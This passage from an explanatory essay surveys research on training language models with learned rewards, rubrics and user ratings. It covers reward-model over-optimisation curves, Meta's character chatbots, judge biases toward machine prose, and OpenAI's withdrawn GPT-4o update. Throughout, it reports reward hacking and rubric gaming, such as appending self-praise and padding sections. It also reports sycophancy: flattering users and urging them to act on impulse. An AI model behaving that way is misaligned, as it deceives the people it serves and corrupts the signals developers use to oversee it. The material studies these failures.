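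For best-of-N, the number of drafts determines the distance, because the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Four drafts give a $d$ of about 0.8, thirty give about 1.6, and 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, give about 3.2. With the illustrative coefficients, reaching the peak at $d = 5$ would take some 200 billion drafts per prompt. But smaller reward models have a larger $b$, so their peaks come at a smaller $d$. The researchers chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 drafts, and its prediction held when they tested it at 60,000.

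Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit. Best-of-N only chooses from answers the starting model already writes, whereas each reinforcement learning update builds on the last, so the policy can keep moving. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, again for illustration, the second formula peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ and returns to zero at about 7.4.

At any given distance from the starting model, true reward was about the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, which a developer could also achieve by ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

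Two kinds of error explain the shape of the curves. One is random noise. If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, the highest-scoring answers are partly good and partly lucky. When both parts follow a bell curve, the expected true gain is the predicted gain multiplied by

$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is about one point above average in true quality. With this kind of error, true quality rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which the patterns in that data no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better up to a page and worse beyond it, but a reward model that has seen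 only short answers will have learned that longer is better.

### Newer work on the curves

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results for these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation.

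One remedy is to collect new judgements on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into $k$ such rounds should add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gain. In the illustration above, four rounds would raise the gain at $d = 7.4$ from zero to about 5. They assumed, but had not tested, that the coefficients stay the same from round to round.

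Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment for four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold judge and much smaller reward models and policies. Retraining helped, most of all when each new reward model was trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far. But for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth under every design they tried. Policies that had over-optimised early often failed to recover if the next round continued from them. Restarting each round from the original model was more reliable but lost some of the progress.

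The most recent revision concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on what any policy can gain from $M$ comparisons in a simplified setting where the true quality of answers follows a bell curve:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Intuitively, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so training can at best find the top answer among those. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

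The formula also suggests that once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the starting model adds no true quality and risks over-optimisation. For example, a company with 100,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 1% (a made-up figure) should stop at a KL divergence of about 7, or $d \approx 2.6$.

Aouad and colleagues checked the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain rose with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. $\log M$ fit almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. If the formula held exactly, doubling the gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

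This weakens the argument that users' reactions are worth training on because they are plentiful, since a hundred times more data brings only a modest improvement. But the theory assumes that researchers choose the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers are promising. Users react to a model's current answers, which is closer to Wolf and colleagues' experiment, where collecting data repeatedly helped.

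### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

All of these experiments used a model in place of people. The best evidence from real users comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta built fifteen versions of the model behind the characters between early 2024 and spring 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

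The goal was engagement, which the team measured in two ways. Breadth is roughly the share of days on which the average user takes part. Depth is how much people who use the characters at all use them, for instance how many messages they send. Both can be measured only after thousands of people have used a finished model for days, so neither can serve directly as a training reward. The team therefore trained reward models. The main one learned from paid raters, who chose the more engaging of two answers. User-signal models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write explicit feedback.

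In each cycle, the team sampled recent conversations, collected new comparisons and retrained the reward models. They then generated several answers per prompt, fine-tuned the policy on the highest-scoring ones, and trained it further with a short stage of direct preference optimisation followed by reinforcement learning. Finally, they ran a week-long test in which about 10% of traffic received the new version and another 10% received the current one.

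The team also tracked win rates, or how often a reward model scores the new version's answer higher than the old version's for the same prompt. A rate of 50% means no predicted change. These were the results for the eight versions after launch:

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
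| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues summarise this as seven of eight versions improving on the one before in both breadth and depth. Their detailed figures are slightly less favourable: seven versions gained in breadth and seven in depth, but only six gained in both. Version 8, for example, gained depth but lost a little breadth. On each measure, five of the seven gains were statistically significant at the 95% level. This is still a strong record for a goal as subjective as being good company, and it shows that a learned reward can lead to real gains with the public when developers keep retraining it and testing the results.

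### The failure of version 12

Version 12 had the best predicted result on user traffic, where the reward model scored its answers higher than version 11's in 70.7% of comparisons. But on internal traffic (staff and contractors' conversations with the model), its win rate was only 43.7%. With real users, breadth was flat and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval from about −5.6% to −0.2%).

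Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. This is the falling part of Gao and colleagues' curve, observed in a commercial product. They also blame version 12 for excessive emoji, although the emoji rate in their appendix rises only from 15.9% to 16.7% of answers.

Afterwards the team decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%, and to treat a wide gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. The evidence for the exact limit is thin. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% and the largest gain in breadth of all, and version 11, which was slightly above 65%, also did very well. The gap between the two kinds of traffic distinguishes version 12 more clearly. It was 27 points for that version, and the next largest was 11, for version 14. But there is only one failure on record, so nobody can say how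 high a win rate or how wide a gap is dangerous.

Another of Meta's tests supports taking small steps with fresh data. The team trained the same model twice with reinforcement learning, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from older versions. Training on the recent prompts gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

The win rates for version 12 came from the preference model, which had learned from paid raters, so version 12's failure is evidence about over-optimizing any learned reward, not about thumbs ratings in particular. Meta objects to thumbs ratings because of four biases the team found in its user-signal models.

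### Four biases in users' thumbs

Users often don't rate a response until they have what they came for. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to plan a dinner party. It asks about allergies, he mentions a guest who can't eat nuts, and he gives the resulting menu a thumbs-up. The log contains a rating for the menu but none for the question that made it safe. A policy trained on such labels will learn to skip the question and immediately produce a long menu, which might include nuts. Nie and colleagues found that their models trained on thumbs ratings favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions.

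Ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, when people exchange thanks and compliments. A student might get an hour of muddled help with physics and then give a thumbs-up to "You'll do brilliantly tomorrow, sleep well!" Training on that rating reinforces the encouragement, regardless of the quality of the physics help. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned to say goodbye for the same reason, and Nie and colleagues compare the problem to the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o.

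The share of positive ratings also differs by type of use. If 90% of ratings in romantic role-play were positive but only 50% of those for generated pictures, a user-signal model could predict many ratings correctly by recognising the type of conversation, while learning little about what makes one picture better than another. This wouldn't affect how a developer ranks several answers to one prompt, because they would all get the same bonus. But if she kept only answers above a fixed score, role-play would fill the training set. The model may also reward a policy for changing the subject, for example by responding to a request for a picture of a castle with romantic role-play.

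Users' moods from earlier turns also affect their ratings. A user who has been laughing at a character's jokes for ten minutes might give a dull film suggestion a thumbs-up, while one who is still annoyed about a refusal might give an excellent suggestion a thumbs-down. A user-signal model could predict both ratings from the earlier turns alone. Nie and colleagues found that their model relied too heavily on such cues and too little on the last answer, which is the only part of the conversation that training can change.

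### What ratings are still good for

Meta kept two of the signals, the predicted chance of a thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user continues, as extra scores for choosing among candidate answers. The main preference model still does most of the ranking. The chosen answers then go into supervised fine-tuning. Meta did not use any of the signals as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

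This is safer because, by the best-of-N formula, choosing the best of ten drafts moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most 1.4, or $d \approx 1.2$, however badly the score misjudges some unusual answer. The winning draft also comes from an existing model that wasn't optimized for the score. The protection is only partial, because small moves can add up over many rounds.

The other use of ratings is monitoring. A company can compare ratings of a new version with those of the old one, or predict them with a user-signal model, as Han and colleagues did for hearts. But in a small study at Meta, scores from the thumbs-up and continuation models agreed well with the preference model, trended upward from version 7 to version 12, and apparently did not reveal that version 12 would fail. Two models that learn from similar conversations can make the same mistake, so a live test or prompts from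 a different source are a better check.

Once developers have identified a fault, they can often test for it precisely and train against it directly, instead of relying on vague ratings. Meta's team found that its characters sometimes repeated themselves until they ran out of space. It added a penalty for overlong answers, among other changes, and reduced these loops by 57.8% in live traffic. The team also found characters answering Hindi speakers in English. It collected training examples that corrected this and cut the failure rate on a difficult test set from 75% to 1.5%.

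These repairs illustrate the method that cautious developers recommend, but the team found the faults in live traffic and does not say that thumbs-down ratings revealed them. The two signals it kept for selection are both positive. It also tested models that predict thumbs-down ratings and written complaints, and found them less consistent. Meta's experience is therefore stronger evidence for keeping ratings out of the direct reward than for the idea that negative ratings are the most useful. Engineers may still learn from reading complaints, even if models that predict complaints aren't useful.

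### Would a better reward model solve the problem?

A supporter of learning from reactions can reply that these problems come from poor reward models, and that better ones are coming. Some of the evidence supports this. Gao and colleagues found that $b$ falls steadily as reward models grow. In the best-of-N illustration, halving $b$ from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the peak from $d = 5$ to $d = 10$ and doubles its height. Training can also tolerate some careless ratings. When Aouad and colleagues randomly reversed a third of their labels, the achievable gain still rose with more data in much the same way.

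But the four biases are systematic, so they don't average out. Because people give thumbs-up at farewells, a perfect predictor of thumbs would predict high ratings there, and a policy trained on it would be rewarded for saying goodbye. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments measured only the gap between a reward model and its labels, not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. A larger reward model or more ratings can close the first gap without narrowing the second.

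To close the second gap, developers would need a reward model that predicts something other than the raw rating. They could estimate how likely a thumbs-up was before the answer appeared, given the user's mood and the type of conversation, and count only the difference between that estimate and the actual rating. They could also reward whole conversations, so that a good question earns part of the reward for the menu that follows. These corrections seem reasonable and might remove much of the bias from moods and types of use. Nie and colleagues call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

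Predicting what people find engaging is hard even with cleaner data. Meta's preference models, trained on paid raters' comparisons, picked the preferred answer in later batches of live chat only 50% to 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining on the new batch raised accuracy to between 63% and 67%. A reward model that goes out of date this quickly can't safely guide a long training run.

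Some unwanted habits come from the training prompts rather than the reward model. In one experiment, the team removed every emoji from the text before scoring it, so that emoji could not raise the score. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was imitating the emoji in the earlier turns of its training conversations, so the team had to clean those prompts as well.

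Even a perfect reward model would have served Meta's purpose, which was engagement, and engagement can rise without quality improving. The team attributes a 1.7% gain in breadth, nearly all of version 9's improvement, to letting characters generate pictures on request. People may well enjoy the pictures, but the gain doesn't show whether the conversation got better. Some qualities did improve alongside engagement. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But programming ability declined. On MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, the original Llama model scored 86.0%, version 7 scored 66.6%, and version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, scored 55.8%.

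## The case for written standards and expert examples

Meta's characters became more engaging because Meta rewarded engagement. People who favour written standards argue that if training improves whatever the reward measures, a company that wants excellent essays should reward excellence in essays. They attribute the poor results so far to asking the wrong judges for too little information.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Autoresearch* that standard reinforcement learning is already good enough to train models to write at a superhuman level, and that the reward model is the obstacle. In their view, a reward model trained on rankings by non-experts inherits the non-experts' limits, so it is least reliable on the expert work that a company most wants to encourage. They propose bringing experts into the reward through rubrics or examples of experts' best work.

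### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, start with a strong language model that reads a prompt together with a reference answer, which stands in for an expert's guidance. The model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for that prompt alone and labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy then writes 16 answers to the prompt. A judge model checks every answer against every criterion, and a formula combines the results:

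$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns those points by avoiding the problem. With a single criterion, such as a correct final number, the formula reduces to the verifiable reward that developers use in mathematics.

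The last step updates the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

In a variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, choosing how to weigh the criteria. This variant did best overall, though fixed weights make it easier to see why an answer got its score.

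The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 scientific ones. They compared rubrics with a simpler reward, in which the judge gave an overall score from 1 to 10 with no rubric. Rubrics raised results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations compared several sources of guidance:

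| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points to the judge's overall score, and the two together added 12. This gives some support to both written standards and expert examples. But HealthBench itself scores answers against rubrics, and the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and testing. The multiple-choice result doesn't have these problems, and the gain there was much smaller.

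Medical answers also contain many facts that a judge can check. Judges can check mathematical answers in detail too, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is correct. Rubrics are harder to apply to essays and stories.

### An essay that meets every criterion

Suppose the prompt asks for a 300-word essay on whether city buses should be free, and the rubric has four items:

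| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| States a clear position in the first paragraph | Essential | 1.0 |
| Gives two concrete facts or examples | Important | 0.7 |
| Answers the objection about cost | Important | 0.7 |
| Avoids factual errors | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights add up to 3.3. The policy writes four essays. The first meets every criterion and scores 1.00. The second and third fail to answer the objection and each score $2.6/3.3 \approx 0.79$. The fourth has no examples and gets a fact wrong, so it scores $1.7/3.3 \approx 0.52$. The average is 0.77 and the standard deviation is 0.17, so GRPO uses values of about +1.3, +0.1, +0.1 and −1.5.

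The rubric ranks the first essay above the second, even though the first is forgettable and a newspaper editor would print the second at once. The first essay opens with "Cities should make buses free." It cites two figures on passenger numbers, admits that fares pay for part of the service, proposes a parking charge to replace them, and ends by restating its position. The second essay follows a hospital cleaner who walks the last two miles home at night because she can't afford a second fare, and it never mentions the city's budget.

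A developer could add "holds the reader's interest" to the checklist, but the judge model would then have to decide what is interesting, which is the kind of judgement the checklist was meant to remove.

A rubric of minimum requirements can also limit learning later in training, because it can eliminate bad essays without rewarding brilliant ones. Once all the policy's essays meet all four criteria, they all score 1.00 and every value in the update is zero. The policy then learns nothing more from this prompt, even if one essay is far better than the others.

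### Judges that compare and give reasons

Comparing answers avoids ties, because a judge choosing between two flawless essays must find a difference other than flaws. Several teams have combined comparison with a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a judge at Alibaba, described in *Writing-Zero*. They started with about 30,000 pairs of texts with known human preferences and kept about 10,000 where the better text stood out most clearly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote sample critiques for 1,000 of these pairs, using general writing principles and principles specific to each pair. Because Claude chose the first text about 60% of the time, they showed it each pair in both orders and kept only the 500 pairs it judged correctly both times.

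After learning from these critiques, the judge was trained with reinforcement learning. It earned a reward when it scored the preferred text higher and lost one when it didn't. This gives judging a checkable answer, although the program checks only whether the judge agrees with the people who labelled the pairs.

The writing model then trained against the judge. For each prompt, it wrote a group of answers, and the method picked one at random as the standard. Answers that beat the standard received a reward of +1, and the rest received −1. Because the standard came from the model's own latest answers, it rose as the model improved.

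Jia and colleagues report steadier improvement and less reward hacking than with a conventional reward model. One common hack in creative writing is to append a long explanation of how well the text meets the request, even when it doesn't. However, the training curves behind the comparison plot scores from another reward model, so they don't establish that readers noticed the improvement.

For *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), also at Alibaba, had professional screenwriters label over 4,000 pairs of story continuations, and added pairs on which several commercial models agreed. On a separate test of 500 pairs judged by screenwriters, their generative reward model agreed with the experts 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a conventional reward model of the same size. Guessing would give 50%.

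The team used this judge to train a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on a large body of fiction. On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred its stories to those the same model wrote before reinforcement learning 72.4% of the time, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time. When only the reward model differed, they preferred stories from the version trained with the generative judge 62.7% of the time. A better judge therefore led to better stories, at least in these readers' opinion. But the judge's choices still differed from the screenwriters' on almost a third of the test pairs, which the team had designed to differ in such things as dialogue and pacing.

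### Judges that prefer machine prose

A judge can also err consistently in one direction. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick out the preferred story from a set of four, using 1,133 story prompts. Language models proposed most of the rankings, and people then checked them or, where the models disagreed strongly, made the choice themselves. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, and several reward models did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell when a person had written the preferred story and models had written the others.

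The team then trained its own 8-billion-parameter reward model on about 100,000 pairs. Some pairs were based on readership figures for stories on a Chinese literary site. For others, a language model made a good human-written story worse in one respect, for example by rewriting only the ending. The reward model reached 75.0%. The researchers also used it to choose the best of 16 stories, and people ranked its choice below its rivals' choices in fewer than 30% of cases. They did not train a writing model against it, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would stay reliable during such training.

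Li and colleagues at Meta found the same bias with much stronger judges. They removed one section from each of a set of good computer science papers, had a model write a replacement of similar length, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 which version was better. The judges chose the model's version between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time, depending on the pairing of writer and judge. When GPT-5.6 first devised a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

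The rubrics had made matters worse by listing the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. A model could satisfy the list by squeezing a summary of the whole paper into each section. The human researchers lost points for details they had deliberately left out.

### Using expert texts as the standard

Li and colleagues based a training method on this failure. They assume that a carefully chosen expert text is better than a current model's attempt at the same passage, so a good rubric should give the expert text the higher score. If a rubric doesn't, it needs revision.

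They revise a single set of instructions that tells a language model how to write a rubric for any passage, rather than revising each rubric separately. Another model receives the current instructions, the average gap between the scores of human-written and model-written sections, and the cases that went wrong. It then proposes a change intended to widen the gap in favor of the human-written sections "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". In a small trial with 13 papers, the human-written sections' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 over several revisions, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics gave credit for economy, careful selection and keeping to a section's purpose.

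The team then used such rubrics to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on three kinds of writing. For papers, the standard was the missing section. For fiction, it was the next passage of a public-domain book, with prize-winning authors supplying the examples for developing the rubrics. For encyclopedia writing, it was a section from a Wikipedia article that the site's editors had rated Good or Featured. GPT-5.6, which had not been the judge in training, scored the results on a scale where the human text gets 10:

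| Writer | Paper sections | Stories | Wikipedia sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human original | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen after training | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Best other model | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

These scores measure how well a text satisfies rubrics that the team developed to distinguish human writing from a model's. They don't directly measure expertise, and they can exceed 10. For paper writing, each model's result is its lowest score across three successive rubrics. On the second rubric, most of the commercial models scored above the human researchers.

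One check suggests that the rubrics measure writing quality. The human advantage over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poorly written ones. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, there would be no obvious reason for the advantage to be larger for better-written papers.

Human evidence for these results is limited. In blind comparisons of sections from their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2. For stories, they preferred it 19 to 1. They are experts on their own papers but not necessarily on fiction, and they had an interest in the outcome. More importantly, they compared the trained model with the starting model, not with the human originals or the strongest commercial models. They report no such test for Wikipedia. The results support the claim that the model improved greatly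 on a weak starting point, but the claim that it writes papers almost as well as experts depends on GPT-5.6's scores.

### Imitating an author's whole work

A developer can also use expert examples without any reward, by training a model to imitate thousands of pages of an author's books. The model has no score to exploit because no judge scores its own attempts.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, compared passages that language models and human writers wrote in the styles of well-known authors. When the models had only instructions and samples, readers with training in creative writing preferred the human writers' passages. After the models were fine-tuned on the authors' complete works, these readers preferred the models' passages.

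This supports the case for expert examples, because it is evidence that language models are not inherently limited to the weak prose of chatbots. But it is not evidence for reinforcement learning, and it concerns imitating existing writers. A model that imitates a great essayist is not being asked to write essays that are better than hers or different from them.

How well imitation works also depends on how the developer uses it. In the HealthBench experiment, copying expert answers gave the worst result of the six. In *Rewarding Creativity*, readers clearly preferred the model after reinforcement learning to the version trained only to imitate about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. Neither experiment trained a model on one author's complete works, so they don't contradict Chakrabarty's finding. They suggest that a modest number of good examples is not enough without some further training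 signal.

### Can a model game a rubric?

Goodhart's law applies to rubrics, as it does to any other measure. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short fiction against a fixed rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Its stories grew repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

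The researchers then trained separate models on one criterion each, such as plot coherence or character development. Over 200 training steps, the stories kept improving on the chosen criterion, but their overall quality rose for about 100 steps and then declined. This is another case of over-optimisation, this time of a written criterion rather than a reward model's hidden preferences.

Li and colleagues' expert-based rubrics had similar problems. After one round of training, their paper-writing model scored 11.0 on the rubric it had trained on. On a second rubric, designed to expose its remaining faults, it scored 7.0, well below the untrained model's 10.4. A second round of training brought this score back to 10.4. In the fiction experiment, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals, and the number of paragraphs fell to about half the human figure.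 Adding a reward from a short program that compared such features with the human text reduced the average sentence to 20 words. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without this correction, so it had not reflected the problem.

Motwani and colleagues respond by changing the grading criteria before the model can exploit them. Training begins with one criterion. Every 100 steps they add another, which gets half of the total weight, and the older criteria share the other half equally. With five criteria, the newest counts for 50% and the others for 12.5% each. The judge compares the model's answers to the same prompt in pairs, and an answer's reward on each criterion is the share of the other answers that it beats.

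The judge in this method is a frozen copy of the model from before training. This may sound circular, but the method relies on a gap between judging and producing, which the researchers define precisely. Let $G$ be the average quality of a single answer from the model, and $V_N$ the average quality of the answer that the same model picks as the best of its own $N$ attempts. The gap exists if

$$V_N - G > 0$$

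for some $N$. To measure it, the team had models with 4 and 8 billion parameters pick their best stories by comparing every pair, with GPT-5.2 as the outside judge of quality. The chosen stories beat single attempts more than half the time even at $N = 2$. The advantage grew with $N$, and was greater for the larger model. A model can therefore supply a useful reward for its own training without being able to write, on a typical attempt, as well as it can judge.

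With changing criteria, the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it also beat the model trained on a fixed rubric 71.4% of the time. The KL penalty usually used to limit reward hacking can evidently also prevent real improvement. Adding it to the method almost eliminated the gain on the same benchmark, leaving a win rate of 50.5% over the starting model.

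The trained model's win rate against a larger Qwen model, which had 14 billion parameters and hadn't received this training, rose from 1.8% to 27.9%, so it still lost most of the time. Changing the criteria may also only delay the gaming, because the target stops changing when the list of criteria runs out.

### What if the judge has the same blind spots?

A model that judges its own work can reward only qualities it can detect. If it rates a worn simile highly, making more comparisons will not correct the error. A different judge model helps only if it has different weaknesses, and the bias toward machine prose appeared in judges from several companies. Judge models also missed many real corrections in the experiments on users' complaints.

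Supporters of expert examples can reply that this is why the standard should come from outside the models. A published novel isn't shaped by the judge's taste, and a rubric that ranks it below a chatbot's imitation is visibly wrong. Li and colleagues also found that rubrics developed with one strong judge worked with another. But a judge still has to apply the rubric, and their untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored machine-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones even with the improved criteria. The researchers suspect a weak judge also explains the poor Wikipedia results.

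Another safeguard is to check the judge on each criterion separately. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to comment on writers' drafts. They defined good feedback by three criteria: it addresses the story's biggest problem, is specific to the story, and would improve the story if the writer followed it. For each criterion, they trained a small reward model on human ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback. The models' predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for whether the advice would help, and 0.54 for whether it addressed the biggest problem. A developer can see from these figures which part of the reward is least reliable, which a single overall score would have hidden.

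### Who chooses the criteria?

Someone still has to decide what counts as good. Motwani and colleagues needed people to specify their list of criteria. In Gunjal and colleagues' method, a language model writes the list, but it works from reference answers that someone chose. Li and colleagues at Meta let the criteria emerge from examples, but prize committees, Wikipedia's editors and the researchers chose those examples. *StoryAlign* uses readership as one of its measures of quality, so it still partly rewards popularity. The Alibaba team behind *Rewarding Creativity* acknowledges that its judge reflects the tastes of particular annotators.

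Experts don't fully agree either. Motwani and colleagues cite a study in which expert judges of creative writing reached a kappa of only about 0.6. A rubric that averages their views may favour work that none of them objects to. Past examples have a related bias, because an essay that breaks with established forms won't resemble the ones that won prizes. The essay about the hospital cleaner would do well only if someone had already thought to value that kind of opening or included something like it among the examples.

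The best reply is that every reward contains such choices, and writing the criteria down lets people see and dispute them. When Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, engineers had to infer from its behaviour what the heart model was scoring highly. Li and colleagues could find out why their first rubrics favoured bloated sections by reading the criteria. An editor who thinks the bus rubric rewards dullness can point to the line about cost and propose making it optional.

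## Do users approve of the better answer?

Training on users' reactions can improve a model only if users tend to approve of the better answer. Occasional mistakes do little harm, but a consistent bias towards one kind of answer doesn't average out. People who want to learn from reactions think approval follows quality closely enough. Those who would use ratings only to find faults, or would replace them with written standards, expect users to consistently reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of truth or good advice.

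*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) takes this worry furthest. It argues that people can't express everything they value by choosing the better of two answers, and that agreement with the user is a simple feature that winning answers tend to share. On this view, more data would not help, because the problem is the question people are asked. If this theoretical argument is right, every collection of preferences should favour agreement, but the evidence is less uniform.

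### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial chatbot is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including fresher data, a different use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

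Some invented numbers show how a mix of rewards can tip. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan. An answer that warns him scores 0.7 on the main reward and 0.6 on predicted thumbs, while an answer that cheers him on scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of $w$ and the main reward has the rest, the warning leads by

$$0.2\,(1-w) - 0.3\,w = 0.2 - 0.5\,w.$$

Training favours the warning when $w$ is below 0.4 and the encouragement when $w$ is above 0.4, even though each answer's score under each reward stays the same. Several small changes that each reduce the main reward's influence could together cross such a threshold.

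OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. The model did well on the company's standard test questions. A small share of users also tried it in a trial where they could rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down and compare them side by side, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the experts' impressions.

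OpenAI had released the update to everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This history doesn't prove that the thumbs reward caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't compare the update with and without that reward. The trial with users is stronger evidence about approval, because it doesn't depend on what caused the change. People who used the model approved of it, by the measures OpenAI had, but OpenAI concluded within days that it was worse. However, user feedback was one of the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it changed its mind. A person who enjoys one flattering answer may object after a weekend of them, and a rating of a single answer can't record that objection.

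### Do people prefer agreement to truth?

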